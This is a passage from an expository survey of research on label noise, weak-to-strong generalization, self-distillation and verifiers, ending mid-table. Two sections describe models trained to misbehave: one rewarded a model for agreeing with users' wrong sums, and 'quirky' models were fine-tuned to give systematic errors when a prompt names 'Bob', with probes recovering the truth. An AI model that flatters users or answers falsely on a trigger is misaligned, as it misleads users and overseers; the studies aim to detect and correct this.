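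The cut-off also became more severe as the model's distribution narrowed, because fewer tokens made up 95% of the probability. Sampling preserved 81% of the model's entropy at the start but only 64% after five rounds, at the same top-p setting.

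## Whether the errors are random or predictable

Taking a model's top answer leaves only those of its labellers' mistakes that the model can predict from the input.

Suppose labellers answer 100 yes-or-no questions. They are right 90% of the time on 80 ordinary questions and 30% of the time on 20 misleading ones, so 78% of their labels are right. With cross-entropy training, the model's probability for each answer converges to the share of labels that give that answer to the question. A model that always gives its most probable answer is therefore right on every ordinary question and wrong on every misleading one. If the labellers made as many errors but spread them evenly, they would be right 78% of the time on every question, and the model's most probable answer would always be right.

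| | Errors concentrated on 20 questions | Errors spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the labels | 78% | 78% |
| Accuracy of the model's top answer | 80% | 100% |
| Lowest possible loss, in nats | 0.38 | 0.53 |

The concentrated errors are easier to predict, so they allow a lower loss. A developer who chose the dataset with the lower loss would get the worse model.

Collecting more labels from the same people changes neither accuracy figure, and taking a majority vote before training doesn't solve the problem either. The majority of five labellers is right on about 83% of the questions, because it sometimes gets a misleading one right by luck, but the majority of 101 labellers is right on only 80%.

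Whether an error is predictable also depends on the model. Suppose a model can work out the right answers but can't tell which questions are misleading. It would treat all 100 questions alike, learn that labellers are right 78% of the time, and score 100%. A more capable model that learned to spot the misleading questions would score 80%.

### Models trained on right and wrong solutions

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch to compare random errors with predictable ones. The main dataset has 5,000 mathematics problems, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly. In one version the errors are random, and in the other a single false rule produces the wrong solution to every problem of a given type. A model that matches the frequencies in either version assigns the correct solution a probability of one half.

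The usual test compares the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution, which exaggerates any preference for the truth. When errors are random, each problem has 12 possible wrong solutions on average. A model that has learned that half of all solutions are wrong, but not which error goes with which problem, would give the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one about 4%. The correct solution would have the higher probability in every comparison, even though the wrong solutions together are just as probable.

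Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrong))

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 59.0% against random errors, and 59.4% on a second dataset. The first figure would have been 77.6% if the only wrong solution counted were the one that appeared in the data. In the pairwise test, the correct solution won 87.4% of comparisons. Measured from 50%, the model's preference was 9 points, which these two measures overstate by factors of about three and four.

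The models showed no preference for correct solutions over the main false rules at any size. The correct solution's share was 43.5% to 48.8%, and 46.7% to 49.3% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, since shorter text tends to be more probable. On the main dataset, models with 26 million parameters or fewer also showed no preference against random errors. This result is less certain because small models assign probability to solutions that never occurred, which lowers the measured share. On the second dataset, models with 12 million parameters or more did show a preference against random errors.

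Even without such a preference, a model can do better with random errors than with predictable ones. When the 12-million-parameter models wrote out their most probable solution to new problems, those trained with random errors got 46.7% right and those trained with a false rule got 31.7%. Random errors spread the wrong half of the probability over many answers, so the correct answer can be the most probable with no more than half.

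The paper's title refers to an explanation that remains unproven. The idea is that training compresses the data, so a model should favour the truth more strongly when the false alternative takes longer to describe. Two experiments in the paper's first version seemed to support this:

- When the number of false rules rose from one to two, the correct solution went from winning 47% of pairwise comparisons to winning 79%. But its share of the probability was 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two.
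- When a single false rule used a longer table of constants, the correct solution's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% against the one error in the data. Against all the errors the rule could have produced, it fell from 55.6% to 51.3%.

In both cases, the apparent gain came from dividing the probability of wrong answers among more answers. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claims that the preference grows with the length of the false description, that consistent errors push the correct solution below chance, and that the preference appears at every size. The second experiment also produced an exception to the main result, because the correct solution's share was 55.6% under the simplest rule even though that rule is a consistent error. The rule corrupts only the first multiplication in a problem, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

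A later experiment varied how easily the model could predict the error. It used larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and counted the same set of possible wrong answers in each condition below. The conditions differed only in how wrong answers were chosen for the training data.

| How the wrong answer was chosen | Correct solution's share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
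| By a formula that the models failed to learn | 53.2–56.1% |
| By the sum of two or three digits in the problem | 47.6–49.2% |
| By one digit in the problem | 43.1–44.7% |

The formula in the second row is deterministic, so anyone who knew it could predict every error. The models did not learn it, and the correct solution had about the same advantage over these errors as over random ones. The effect of errors therefore depends on whether the model can predict them, not on whether they follow a rule.

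At 474 million parameters, the correct solution was still more probable than the wrong answer determined by the digit, by 65% to 35%, so the last row does not show that the models gave the false answers a higher probability than the correct ones. The correct solution's share of the total probability may have fallen because the models' arithmetic predictions were less confident.

### Accuracy and usefulness

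If predictable errors carry over and random ones do not, labellers' accuracy is a poor guide to how useful their labels are. Labellers who are right 70% of the time on each of the 100 questions are less accurate than labellers who are right 78% of the time overall but fail on the misleading ones. But a model trained on the first group's labels would score 100%, while one trained on the second group's would score 80%.

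Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a similar result for a student that learns by minimising squared error. In the simplest case, the student can represent some patterns and not others. It inherits the part of its teacher's error that fits the patterns it can represent and filters out the rest:

student's error = error with correct labels + representable part of the teacher's error

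Suppose one teacher has a squared error of 10, but the student can represent only 1 of that 10. Another has a squared error of 4, all of which the student can represent. The second teacher is more accurate but adds four times as much error to the student. In an example from the paper, teachers with an average error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other.

Developers who combine several teachers can therefore make a mistake by giving the most weight to the most accurate ones. In a simulation, the correlation between teachers' accuracy and their value to the student was 0.70 when their errors had no particular structure, but 0.34 when the errors were structured. These results cover linear students and artificial data, and Li and Cai leave cross-entropy as an open problem.

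### What labels alone can correct

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides a labelling error into parts that come from the item (an ambiguous question, for example), the annotator (a lack of medical knowledge) and the moment (tiredness). Averaging many labels removes the errors of the moment, but correcting an annotator's habitual errors requires estimating those habits.

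If developers know the error rates, they can reverse their effect. When annotators mislabelled wolves more often than dogs in the earlier example, the model learned a probability of 0.5p + 0.1 for "wolf", where p was the true probability. Subtracting 0.1 and doubling the result turns a learned 45% back into the true 70%. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) explains why this doesn't work when the rates are unknown. The same 45% could come from perfect labels and a true probability of 45%, and no number of labels could distinguish the two explanations.

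Agreement between annotators can provide the missing rates. Suppose that three people answer the same yes-or-no questions, that their errors are independent, and that they are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Two people with accuracies a and b agree at a rate of

½ + ½(2a − 1)(2b − 1)

so the three pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of the questions. Working backwards from those three figures gives the three accuracies, although nobody has looked up a single answer. Two annotators would not be enough, because they provide only one rate of agreement for two unknown accuracies. *InstanT* (2023) reproduces a proof that three independent labels per item are also necessary when the error rates vary from item to item.

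When there are two possible labels, three annotators with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree with each other as often as three with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) therefore assume that no annotator does worse than guessing, which the labels can't confirm.

In 1979, Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method for estimating true answers from annotators' labels. It keeps a table of error rates for each annotator, and alternates between using the tables to estimate the answers and updating the tables to match. Developers usually run it first, then train the model only on the estimated answers.

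Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, instead estimate each annotator's reliability while the model trains. They treat a label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess among K options:

P(label) = βq(label | x) + (1 − β)/K

Here β is the annotator's reliability, which training adjusts along with the model. The gradient for each label equals the ordinary cross-entropy gradient times the estimated probability that the annotator was not guessing. Suppose an annotator chooses between two options and picks the one to which the model assigns a 10% probability. The label's gradient is 64% of its ordinary size if β is 0.9, but only 2% if β is 0.1.

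On three datasets with real annotators of very uneven quality, this method beat every alternative in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 2.9 percentage points. It also works when each item has only one label, because the model can compare annotators across similar items. In one such test, on spotting personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions, it raised accuracy from 84.7% to 92.4%. Ghiasvand and colleagues had widened the differences between annotators by keeping only the most and least reliable ones. On a fourth dataset, whose trained annotators were about equally good, the method made almost no difference.

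### Errors that labellers share

All these methods depend on labellers making different mistakes. Suppose three of the labellers from the 100-question example answer every question, and each kind of question has as many "yes" answers as "no". Any two of them agree on 77.2% of the questions. If we assume that their errors are independent, we would calculate that each labeller is right about 87% of the time, but the real figure is 78%. We couldn't detect this overestimate from the three sets of labels, because independent labellers who were right 87% of the time on every question would produce the same pattern of agreement.

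With more labels per question, the 20 misleading questions would stand out, since labellers split 70 to 30 on them and 90 to 10 on the others. But we couldn't tell from the labels alone that the majority is wrong on these questions, because 20 hard questions that 70% of labellers got right would produce the same split.

Li and Cai explain why disagreements between labellers reveal how their errors differ, but not what those errors have in common. If the truth changed and every labeller's error changed by the same amount in the opposite direction, the labels would stay the same. They construct two cases where the labels are identical but the best way to weight the labellers is reversed. Telling the cases apart requires some correct labels.

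Large shared errors are common among language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On 1,000 items, all nine were wrong 51 times, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. If φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, k models are worth this many independent votes:

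k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With an error correlation φ of 0.391, nine models count as 2.18 independent votes, and no number of similar models would count as more than about 2.6. The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from independent voters with the same error rates. The Dawid–Skene method and weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and independent voters. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people, so the experiment could not detect errors that the models shared with that majority.

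One of *REALM*'s simulations seems to contradict the argument that shared errors can't be corrected, but the correction probably came from knowledge the model had acquired in pretraining. The simulation used two-option questions about everyday physics, and two of the three annotators were right only 10% of the time, so they usually agreed on the wrong answer. The labels therefore fit the reversed answers better than the true ones. Even so, the largest model reached 76.5% accuracy with *REALM*, compared with 26.3% with ordinary training and 77.8% with correct labels. The correction also depended heavily on the learning rate for the reliability estimates. When Ghiasvand and colleagues lowered it from 0.5 to 0.1, a smaller model's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 41.9%.

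Information from outside the labels can expose a shared error. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues, 2026) studies data that language models extract from scientific papers, where one paper's error can spread to later ones. Of 112 extracted values that had passed the usual checks, 30 were defective. Simple rules, mostly about which values a crystal's symmetry allows, caught 21 of them without any correct values for comparison.

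Where no such rules exist, experts can check a random sample. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) describes a method for this that doesn't require annotators to be independent or unbiased, as long as the experts are right. The experts can check more of the items on which annotators disagree, but every item must have some chance of being selected. If experts skipped the items on which all annotators agreed, they would miss the errors that all annotators made.

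### Describing the labeller to the model

Developers who know how their labels are biased, but can't replace them, could try evaluation-conditioned training. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, add a description of the evaluator to each training prompt. When people later use the model, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in the training data. This is meant to make the model associate the bias with the training evaluators and stop reproducing it for the new one.

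In their first experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political texts written from four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each prompt named the viewpoint. They then tested the model on pairs of requests to argue opposite sides of an issue, using the label "UNBIASED", which had not appeared in training.

The second experiment used reinforcement learning instead of cross-entropy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct, and earned a reward for agreeing even when the user was wrong. Each prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed, and in the test prompts the evaluator could not be swayed at all.

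| Measure | Untrained on this data | No description | Shuffled descriptions | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed political answers | 82.0% | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% |
| Agreement with wrong sums | 47.4% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |
| Accuracy on sums | 52.6% | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% |

Shuffling the descriptions among the prompts removed the benefit, so the gains came from matching each description to its evaluator, not from the extra text. But the political model recovered less than half of the even-handedness it had lost in the biased training. The language model that graded the answers was closely related to the one that wrote the training texts, which may have favoured the method. In the arithmetic experiment, three of the nine training runs kept the original model's tendency to agree.

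Minimising the loss on examples that describe their evaluator in the input doesn't guarantee that the model will answer well when the input describes an ideal evaluator. The training targets are the answers that a particular evaluator would reward or write. None come from an ideal evaluator, so the result depends on how the model generalises. Developers also can't describe a bias they don't know about, and they may not know about one that everyone involved shares.

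### Wrong answers from models that represent the truth

A model that has learned its labellers' errors may still represent the right answers internally. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, the error was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They trained 96 such models from 12 datasets and eight base models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

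They then fitted probes, simple linear classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict the right answers in Alice's prompts. On Bob's prompts, the best kind of probe still mostly tracked the truth. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true example above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. By this measure, the best kind recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance, and 75% when Bob's questions were harder than any used to fit the probe.

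In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is nearly always the one the model is about to give, so a probe could have learned to detect either. This is the same ambiguity as between the direct translator and the human simulator. Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the correct answer, while some on later layers tracked the model's output.

Mallen and colleagues also trained detectors to recognise the model's normal activations on Alice's easy questions. The detectors could usually distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions, scoring up to 0.95 on the same scale. Training them required no examples of Bob's errors, but it did require questions on which the model was known to be truthful.

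The main reason for caution is that these models also trained on correct answers. They had to represent the truth to answer Alice's questions, which were often about the same facts that Bob got wrong. A model trained only on its labellers' answers doesn't have to do this, so its internal representation of the truth could be weaker or harder to find.

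## How completely training fits its targets

With unlimited labels, a flexible student that reaches the lowest possible loss copies its labeller perfectly, as Burns and colleagues point out about their own students. In practice, data is limited, developers often stop training early or penalise large weights, and gradient descent learns some patterns much sooner than others. Any of these can keep a labeller's mistakes out of a model. But limited data can also lead a large network to memorise the wrong label on a single example, a mistake that many similar examples would have averaged out.

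### Memorising random labels

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that deep networks can fit random labels, so they have enough capacity to memorise every mistake in an ordinary dataset. The same year, David Rolnick and colleagues found that networks can still classify new images well after training on heavily mislabelled data. Devansh Arpit and colleagues found that networks often learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual examples. Correct labels on thousands of wolf images push the weights in similar directions, while random mistakes push them in conflicting ones. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites a later result that a large network must move its weights far from their starting values to fit the mistakes.

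These findings made early stopping a standard defence against label noise, but large networks may not need it. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained image classifiers on 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, plus 1,400 cars with random labels. As small or shallow networks memorised the cars' labels, they became worse at telling new cats from new dogs. Larger, deeper networks did best after fitting every random label, and stopping early had no visible benefit. The same happened with cross-entropy instead of squared error, and when the random labels were on cats and dogs.

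To explain how this is possible, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analysed a kernel model, whose features stay fixed during training. One part of the model learns the shared rule and another can store individual labels. After complete training, the model keeps a fraction s/(s + b) of a pattern with variance s, where b is the strength of the storing part relative to the rule-learning part. The storing part therefore acts like a penalty on large weights. If b is too small, fitting the random labels distorts the learned rule, and early stopping helps. At the best value of b, complete training beats every earlier stopping point. The theory doesn't explain how a deep network would reach this balance.

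Language models can also memorise wrong labels without losing much accuracy on new examples. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer from scratch on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of which had a random answer that was wrong in every digit. They tracked the first digit of the model's answers. By step 4,000, the model gave the correct digit for almost all the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen the correct answers to them. After about step 5,000, it began to memorise the wrong answers. By the end, it reproduced nearly all of them and was still almost perfect on new sums.

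The model seems to still compute the correct sum and then replace it with the wrong label. When Du and colleagues read predictions from an intermediate layer, they found the correct digit for about 50% of the memorised examples and the wrong label for about 10%. One layer later, the figures were about 0% and 100%. Results were similar when 2% or 10% of the training answers were wrong, but the researchers expect performance on new sums to collapse at much higher error rates.

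Models don't always learn the shared pattern before they memorise wrong labels. On other arithmetic tasks, *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that models memorised wrong labels faster than correct ones. They soon reached 100% accuracy on the training data but improved significantly on new problems only much later, so stopping training once they had memorised the data would have prevented most of that improvement. Both studies used small models and artificial tasks, so they don't establish which order to expect when developers fine-tune a large pretrained model.

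### Overfitting within a single pass

A student can also fit its teacher's labels too closely before it has seen any example twice. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, accuracy usually rose throughout training when teacher and student were close in size. When the student was much larger, accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of one pass through the data. No example had been repeated by then, so the student was probably learning patterns in the teacher's mistakes that carried over to new inputs.

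Burns and colleagues used true labels to choose when to stop training. Compared with training to the end, this raised the share of the gap recovered by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on language tasks. On language tasks, it was also 10 points better than stopping when the student best matched the weak labels. The best scores may be slightly too high because each is the highest of many noisy measurements. These results show how much overfitting reduces the share recovered, but they don't provide a way to avoid it without true labels.

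Some of that harm is avoidable. When the models differed greatly in size, using true labels rather than weak ones to choose when to stop training gave a 15-point advantage, which the confidence loss cut to about 5. In reward modelling, ideal stopping combined with extra training on the text of the conversations brought recovery to about 30–40%.

The students did copy some mistakes. Their agreement with their teachers was often noticeably higher than the teachers' accuracy. Suppose a teacher is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, and a student agrees with it on 95% of those and on 60% of the rest. Overall agreement is 84.5%, whereas a student that copied only correct answers could agree on at most 70%. The student is right on 78.5% of the questions (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4), and copying more mistakes would lower that figure.

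Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones, despite their greater capacity and even without early stopping. They suggest that it is hard for a pretrained model to fit another model's errors from limited data. In an experiment with artificial errors, students did better when the errors were harder to imitate. Whether a student copies a mistake therefore depends on how easily that student can learn it, which size alone does not determine.

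### Mistakes that the student cannot express

Several recent theories relate a student's improvement to its disagreement with its teacher. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measure each model's error by the forward KL from the truth, and prove that

|student's error − teacher's error| ≤ C √KL(teacher ‖ student)

where C is a constant and every predicted probability must be above zero. Cross-entropy training minimises the divergence on the right, so it reduces the largest possible improvement together with the largest possible harm. Calibration has a similar limit. If the divergence is 0.01 nats, the two models' calibration errors can differ by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 2.

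This bound allows a student to improve but doesn't guarantee it. In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025), the same five researchers prove a guarantee for students that minimise reverse KL:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − KL(student ‖ teacher)

The proof requires that the student can express the truth and that the set of predictions it can express is convex, meaning that any mixture of two predictions in the set is also in the set.

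Suppose the true probabilities for a photograph are 0.6 for a dog and 0.2 each for a wolf and a fox, but the teacher gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The features that the student learned in pretraining do not distinguish wolves from foxes here, so it must give both the same probability. The best predictions it can make are these:

| Model | Dog | Wolf | Fox | Error in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.109 |
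| Student trained with reverse KL | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.004 |
| Student trained with cross-entropy | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.020 |

The divergence from the first student to the teacher is 0.105 nats, exactly the difference between their errors. Both students improve on the teacher because they can represent the true probabilities but not the teacher's mistake. Reverse KL has the stronger guarantee, but cross-entropy would have done better if the true probabilities had been 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25.

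Fine-tuning only the last layer of a well-pretrained network comes closest to meeting the theorem's conditions. Even then, the softmax usually makes the set of possible predictions non-convex. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, avoid both conditions by averaging over the teachers and students that training might produce:

average student error ≤ average teacher error − average KL(student ‖ teacher) + ε

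The remainder ε is zero, and the improvement equals the disagreement, when the student's prediction matches a suitable average over all the teachers that could have led to that student. Teachers trained on different samples make different random mistakes, and such a student reproduces only what the teachers have in common. Nobody can compute this average directly, but training students on the combined predictions of several teachers lowered the students' loss.

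Xu and colleagues also work out a case with squared error. A linear teacher has d weights that vary randomly with variance B, and a very wide student trains on n of its labels, where n is smaller than d. The student's average error is lower than the teacher's by at least B(1 − n/d). With B = 4 and half as many labels as weights, the improvement is at least 2. The example favours the student because almost everything the teacher predicts is random variation, so the student loses little by leaving some of it out.

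### Reverse cross-entropy and uncertain teachers

Reverse cross-entropy swaps the two distributions in the ordinary loss:

−Σ q(y) log p(y)

where p is the teacher's distribution and q the student's. If the teacher gives "yes" 90%, ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the student also gives it 90%. The reverse loss is lowest when the student gives it 100%, since any probability moved to "no" raises the loss. Now suppose the teacher becomes less sure and gives "yes" only 54%. The ordinary target falls to 54%, but the reverse target is still 100%. Xu and colleagues prove this for two-answer questions in general: moving every label towards 50% doesn't change which student has the lowest reverse loss.

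Reverse cross-entropy therefore trains the student to choose the teacher's most likely answer, regardless of how confident the teacher was. This helps only if that answer is usually right, and it also makes the student overconfident. Reverse KL has an extra term that rewards uncertainty in the student, so a student that can match the teacher's 54% confidence would do so.

When Xu and colleagues artificially weakened the teacher's confidence, students trained with the reverse loss remained accurate even with labels extremely close to 50%, while the accuracy of students trained with ordinary cross-entropy dropped quickly. With unaltered labels, the results depended on the task. On data about which answers people find more helpful, the reverse loss gave higher accuracy for all six pairs of teacher and student. On data about harmlessness, where students were already more than 90% accurate, ordinary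 cross-entropy gave higher accuracy for five of the six pairs. Using the reverse loss only for the teacher's least confident labels gave higher accuracy than ordinary cross-entropy in all 12 comparisons, by 0.03 to 3.2 percentage points.

### Learning some directions before others

Early stopping works because a student picks up different parts of its teacher's predictions at different speeds. In linear regression, inputs vary more in some directions than in others, and gradient descent learns the high-variance directions first. After training time t, a student that starts from zero has picked up a fraction

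1 − e^(−λt)

of the teacher's weight along a direction with variance λ. Suppose the task depends only on a direction with variance 1, and the teacher also has a mistaken weight along a direction with variance 0.01. At t = 5, the student has 99% of the useful weight and 5% of the mistaken one. At t = 500, it has 99% of the mistaken one too.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, turn this into a bound for students that see each example once:

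inherited error ≤ teacher's error in learned directions + 4δ² × teacher's error in the rest

Here δ is a number below one half that sets which directions count as learned. If the teacher has an error of 2 in the learned directions and 8 in the rest, then with δ = 0.1 the student inherits at most 2.32 of the teacher's total error of 10. The student's own fitting error adds to this. Wu and colleagues prove that, given enough labels, the student still has a lower error than its teacher, assuming that both models can express the task and that the task lies in a limited number of directions.

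If the teacher can't represent part of the task, filtering does not restore it. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) proves that in that case no stopping time gives more than a constant-factor improvement. Even when the teacher can represent everything, different parts of a task may need different stopping times. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves for a simplified model that early stopping also preserves features the student learned in pretraining for other tasks.

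### Too few labels to copy the teacher

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* shows that a student can outperform its teacher without being larger or stopping training early. Teacher and student are linear models with the same number of weights, p, and each trains until it fits its data exactly, using the smallest weights that do so. If the student sees at least p inputs labelled by the teacher, they determine every weight and the student is an exact copy. With fewer labels, the student keeps only the part of the teacher's weights that its inputs determine.

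Losing part of the teacher isn't automatically useful. If inputs varied equally in every direction, m labels would give, on average,

student's error = (m/p) × teacher's error + (1 − m/p) × error of always predicting zero

so the student could beat only a teacher that was worse than no prediction at all. The result changes when the variance falls from one direction to the next, here as 1/i^α for direction i. The student then tends to keep more of the high-variance directions, and what it loses can contain more error than useful signal.

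In simulations with 400 weights and a teacher trained on 200 noisy examples, the student outperformed its teacher with more than about 17 labels when α was 1.8, and with more than about 38 when α was 2.2. The advantage disappeared at 400 labels because the student became a copy of the teacher. With noisier data and α at 2.2, the student was better than the teacher with one or two labels, worse with 3 to 29, and better again above that.

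The paper also considers models with different sets of random features, where the student can outperform the teacher only if it has more features. When there are fewer labels than features, the number of labels must again fall within a limited range for this to happen. When there are fewer features than labels, additional labels only help. The proofs cover only linear models, but they are consistent with the earlier evidence from language models that too many teacher labels do harm.

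### Why correction fails with exact error rates

Memorisation can also defeat a correction that would be perfect with unlimited data. Forward correction passes the model's prediction through the table of error rates before comparing it with the label:

loss = −log Σᵢ q(i | x) T(i, label)

With enough data, the model with the lowest corrected loss gives the true probabilities. Researchers usually blame poor results in practice on inaccurate estimates of the table of label-error rates. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, tested this explanation by supplying the exact table while training networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs. Accuracy rose above that of uncorrected training, peaked, and then fell until the correction made no difference.

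The hurried annotators are right 60% of the time and choose each wrong animal 20% of the time. Suppose one of them labels a wolf "dog", and the network can fit that photograph separately from all others. If it gives "wolf" a probability of 1, the corrected loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61 nats. If it gives "dog" a probability of 1, the loss is −log 0.6, or 0.51 nats, which is the lowest possible. In the table, a "dog" label most often comes from a dog, and a single label can't show that this photograph is an exception. A network that memorises every label therefore reproduces the annotators' 60% accuracy on its training photographs, with or without the correction.

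The correction slows memorisation. For a model that gives "dog" 0.5, "wolf" 0.3 and "fox" 0.2, a "dog" label normally produces a gradient of −0.5 on the "dog" logit. With the correction, the gradient is −0.25, because the table raises the estimated probability of a dog only to 0.75. The update is half as large but in the same direction, and it recurs on every pass through the data.

Feng and colleagues derive the final collapse by assuming that the training set contains every possible photograph once. This assumption leaves out generalisation from one photograph to another, which kept the large networks accurate in Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's experiment. The derivation therefore explains the predictions on memorised photographs better than it explains the fall in accuracy on new ones.

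Feng and colleagues also prove that noisy labels carry less information than clean ones. If the three animals are equally common, a correct label provides 1.10 nats of information about the animal, while a hurried annotator's label provides 0.15. Knowing the table does not recover the missing information.

Restricting what the network can memorise helped most when the noise was heavy. Feng and colleagues froze a network pretrained without labels, trained only a linear classifier on top, and blended pairs of training images. When they replaced 90% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random, this restricted version reached 82.5% accuracy, compared with 42.9% for ordinary forward correction. When they replaced 20% of the CIFAR-100 labels, it did slightly worse than ordinary correction, at 60.5% against 61.5%. On a large set of clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors, it scored 61.9%,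 compared with 69.8% for ordinary correction and 72.2% when they trained the whole network.

Collecting more labels for each photograph also helped, because it makes one annotator's mistake easier to spot. As Feng and colleagues increased the number of labels per photograph from one to ten, accuracy with forward correction approached that of a method supplied with a record of exactly which labels were right, and the corrected model's probabilities were much better calibrated.

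## Whether new information enters the loop

On average, a model learns nothing from its own samples at temperature 1. Apple's simple self-distillation changes the temperature and discards unlikely tokens, but neither step depends on whether an answer is right. A model becomes reliably more accurate only if something favours right answers over wrong ones. For this, researchers have tried outside checks, the model's own judgement, hints shown to a copy of the model, and a search for answers that agree with one another.

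### Training on accepted answers

A verifier is a check, such as running tests on a program, that decides which outputs to keep as targets. If it accepts output y with probability a(y), the target distribution becomes

q(y) a(y) / Σ q(z) a(z)

which is the model's own distribution conditioned on acceptance. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, and the check passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 27 right ones and 7 wrong ones pass, so 79% of the targets are right. A check that passes right and wrong answers equally often leaves the figure at 30%, however many answers it discards.

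Only the ratio of the two pass rates matters. A stricter check that passes 45% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones also gives 79%, though the model has to write twice as many answers to fill the same dataset.

If the check's mistakes are random, a second round raises the odds of a right answer ninefold again, and 97% of the targets are right. If the check always passes or always rejects a given answer, the second round changes nothing. Every answer the model now gives already passes, so its accuracy stays at 79%.

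A check also can't supply an answer that the model never produces. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, eight attempts will include a solution in only 8% of cases, and 32 attempts in 28%.

### What a verifier's mistakes cost

In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how a verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, affects what a model learns. They started with a 4-billion-parameter model that solved 20.4% of 470 new programming problems, then trained it on 1,300 of its own programs, varying how many passed every test.

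| Targets that passed every test | Gain on new problems, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 |
| 87.5% | 6.3 |
| 75% | 5.4 |
| 50% | 3.6 |
| 25% | 1.9 |

The gain was almost exactly proportional to precision. Wrong programs reduced the benefit but did not make the model worse than at the start. In a related experiment, training on programs that each failed at least one test left accuracy unchanged, and training on programs that passed at least half of their tests, but not all, raised it by 2.1 points. A failing program probably still contains a lot of correct code. The training data also included correct example solutions, which may have limited the damage.

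When Zhou and colleagues hid three-quarters of the correct programs but kept the number of targets per problem the same, accuracy fell by only 0.03 points. Replacing a quarter of the targets with wrong programs lowered it by 1.58 points. Raising the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32 added 1.6 points when programs had to pass every test, but had no clear effect when the check accepted programs that were only partly correct.

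These results apply to training on a filtered dataset. In reinforcement learning, a verifier that rejects a right answer penalises the model for giving it. When Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, rejecting a quarter of right answers cut the model's average score on its own training attempts from 0.696 to 0.608. Their estimates of the effect on new problems were too uncertain to compare the two kinds of verifier mistake.

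The check can also be much simpler than a full test of correctness. In another experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote complete video games from short descriptions, and the verifier checked only whether each game launched without errors. After three rounds, the share of games that launched rose from 8.8% to 42.2% on types of game that the model had not trained on. According to a blind judge, the number of games that both launched and followed their description rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100. One round with this strict check brought a gain of about 5 points, while one round with a lenient check that accepted 887 of 888 candidates brought no improvement. In both cases the new information came from the game engine's verdicts, and the lenient verdicts contained almost none.

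### Models that check their own answers

Lee and Liang removed the outside check and gave their models only questions. Each model wrote eight solutions per question, then judged each solution in three ways: it predicted the question from the solution and compared the prediction with the real question, looked for errors of fact and logic, and decided whether the answer was correct. It made each judgement five times, and a solution became a target only if it passed all 15.

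The table shows the gain in percentage points, averaged over two benchmarks in each subject.

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.2 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
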